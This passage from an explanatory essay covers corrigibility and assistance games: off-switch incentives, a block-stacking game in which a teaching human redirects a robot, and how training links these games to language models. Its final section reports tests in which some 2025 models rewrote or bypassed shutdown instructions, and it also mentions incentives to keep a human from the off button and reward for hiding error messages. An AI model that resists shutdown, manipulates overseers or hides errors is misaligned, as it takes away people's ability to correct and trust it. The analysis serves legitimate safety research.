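A larger gap is that the two-number score stops R from disobeying a shutdown command but not from preventing one. In this model H has already decided whether to give the command when R makes its choice. R gets the full score for obedience whether she tells it to shut down or to carry on, as long as it obeys. The first numbers are therefore tied, so an R that could influence her decision would choose by the second, and it will usually get more work done if she lets it carry on. It would then have a reason to talk her out of the command or keep her away from the button, which is one of the incentives that Soares and colleagues wanted to remove.

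It also changes why R defers. In the original game, R leaves the switch alone because it can learn something about what H wants from her choice. Here R obeys because its designers have ranked obedience first, so the off switch works even if R has learned the wrong preferences. Carey had asked for something similar. The disadvantage is that R also obeys commands H gives by mistake.

### A block that fits both plans

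An off switch stops R without telling it what to do instead. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study whether H can redirect R through her ordinary actions in a game with no off switch. Fernández Fisac had led the earlier kitchen experiments on teaching. The paper calls R "corrigible" if H can get the result she wants whatever R believed at the start, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

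H and R each add one block, in turn, to a stack of two. H wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

Suppose H wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. Under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, R assumes that she acts as an expert working alone. An expert who wants the wide shape always starts at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start in either place, so she starts at the side half the time. If *b* is the probability R first gave to the wide shape, its new probability is 2*b* / (1 + *b*):

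| R's first belief in the wide shape | After H places a block at the side |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

These are upper limits that already assume H never makes a mistake, so being more careful won't help her. The same kind of limit appears whenever an action is best under more than one goal.

If R's initial probability that H wants the wide shape is below one third, nothing H can do within the game will get her that shape. When she puts a block at the side, R still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the next one on top. When she puts a block on top, R is sure she wants the tall shape and puts the next one at the side. R builds the tall shape in both cases, even though it shares her goal and updates its beliefs correctly under its model.

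### How teaching removes the ceiling

The solution is for R to assume that H chooses her block with R's reaction in mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate this in four steps:

1. Work out what an expert H would do if she were alone.
2. Work out how a simple R would respond if it took her for that expert. This R usually picks the response it thinks best, but sometimes picks the other.
3. Find the best action for an H who expects that simple R.
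4. Have the real R interpret H's action as coming from this teaching H.

With a first belief of 20 percent in the wide shape and a moderately noisy simple R, H's options in the third step have these values:

| H wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

An H who wants the wide shape should therefore start at the side, and an H who wants the tall one should start on top, so the two goals no longer share a best action. When the real R sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that H wants the wide shape and finishes building that shape. This works for any initial probability between 0 and 100 percent that R gives to H wanting the wide shape.

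The noise in the second step is essential. If the simple R always chose what it thought best, it would build the tall shape whatever H did. Both of her actions would then be worth the same to her, so her choice would convey no information. Because the simple R might make a mistake, placing a block at the side gives her some chance of getting the wide shape, and a perfectly rational H would act on even a tiny advantage. Real people aren't perfectly rational, so their signal becomes unreliable as that advantage shrinks.

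Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in games that meet two conditions. First, no action may be a best teaching action for more than one goal. Second, after H's teaching action, the team must still be able to do as well as if R had known her goal from the start.

These conditions are demanding. If H has two possible actions, she can separate at most two goals in one move. The paperclip game from 2016 fails the second condition, because H gives up a little immediate value when she makes one of each item. The block game meets both conditions, and the calculation is quick because its length grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. In some other games, one action fits several goals even after teaching, so more than one step is needed. The Minecraft game, for example, has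 far too many possible houses for H to separate in one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such games for later work.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on this example, with a simulated H. A real person might not be trying to teach R. Suppose H wants the wide shape 20 percent of the time, R starts with that probability, and H simply acts as an expert. When she wants the tall shape, she puts her block at the side half the time, and R misreads her. The team then averages 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 if R used ordinary inference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their R still gives H more control because its response depends on what she does. That is a fair defense if she knows how R will interpret her, but otherwise she has more influence over the robot without knowing how to use it.

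### Training in place of explicit doubt

Language models don't contain a list of possible human goals with a probability for each, so it isn't obvious that any of these games describes them. The games are linked to language models through training. Solving one of the games means finding the behavior that earns the most on average, and reinforcement learning also favors such behavior, whatever happens inside the machine.

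If developers trained a model on thousands of decisions like the one in the original game and scored each decision by its real value to the user, asking a reliable user would score higher on average than acting at once, so the model would learn to ask without representing any doubt. The agents in CHAI's work on learning when to hand over to an expert also don't need a probability for every human goal.

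The same argument applies to the less welcome results. Garber and colleagues note that their conclusions hold for any learning algorithm that can find the best policies, so a model trained on the file-deletion game with such an algorithm would learn to run legacy code without asking.

In practice, developers can't score a model by its real value to people. Emmons and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to solve an assistance game in which H can only say which of two attempts she prefers. They cite other research showing that this method can reward a model for hiding error messages, the opposite of what R does in their logging example. A score that counts only finished tasks is worse for the off switch because, as in the coffee robot example, a model that stops when asked will finish fewer tasks.

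### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have tested directly whether language models let people shut them down. Benavoli and colleagues describe, in slightly simplified form, an experiment by Schlatter and others. A model has three tasks, and during the first it learns that starting the next one will trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, while others rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction and kept working. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, were among those that sometimes avoided shutdown.

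Benavoli and colleagues interpret the models' failure to comply with the shutdown instruction as what expected utility theory predicts when finishing the task is worth more than complying. The experiment is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it. The models were told to complete three tasks and to allow themselves to be shut down. A model that had learned in training to put tasks first could ignore the shutdown without calculating anything about its own future.

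Developers generally intend the system prompt, which sets the rules for a conversation, to take precedence over what a user writes. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt should therefore have made the models comply more often, but it made most of them more likely to resist. This result counts against the idea that the models were merely confused about which instruction mattered more, and it is a serious failure of control whatever caused it. It also shows that training had not given these models anything like the strict ranking of system-level instructions above user instructions that Benavoli and colleagues recommend.

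It is still not evidence that the models valued staying on. A better test would announce the shutdown only after the model had finished its last task. The coffee robot has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee, and neither does a model that is only trying to finish its tasks. If a model still resisted, its resistance would need a different explanation.
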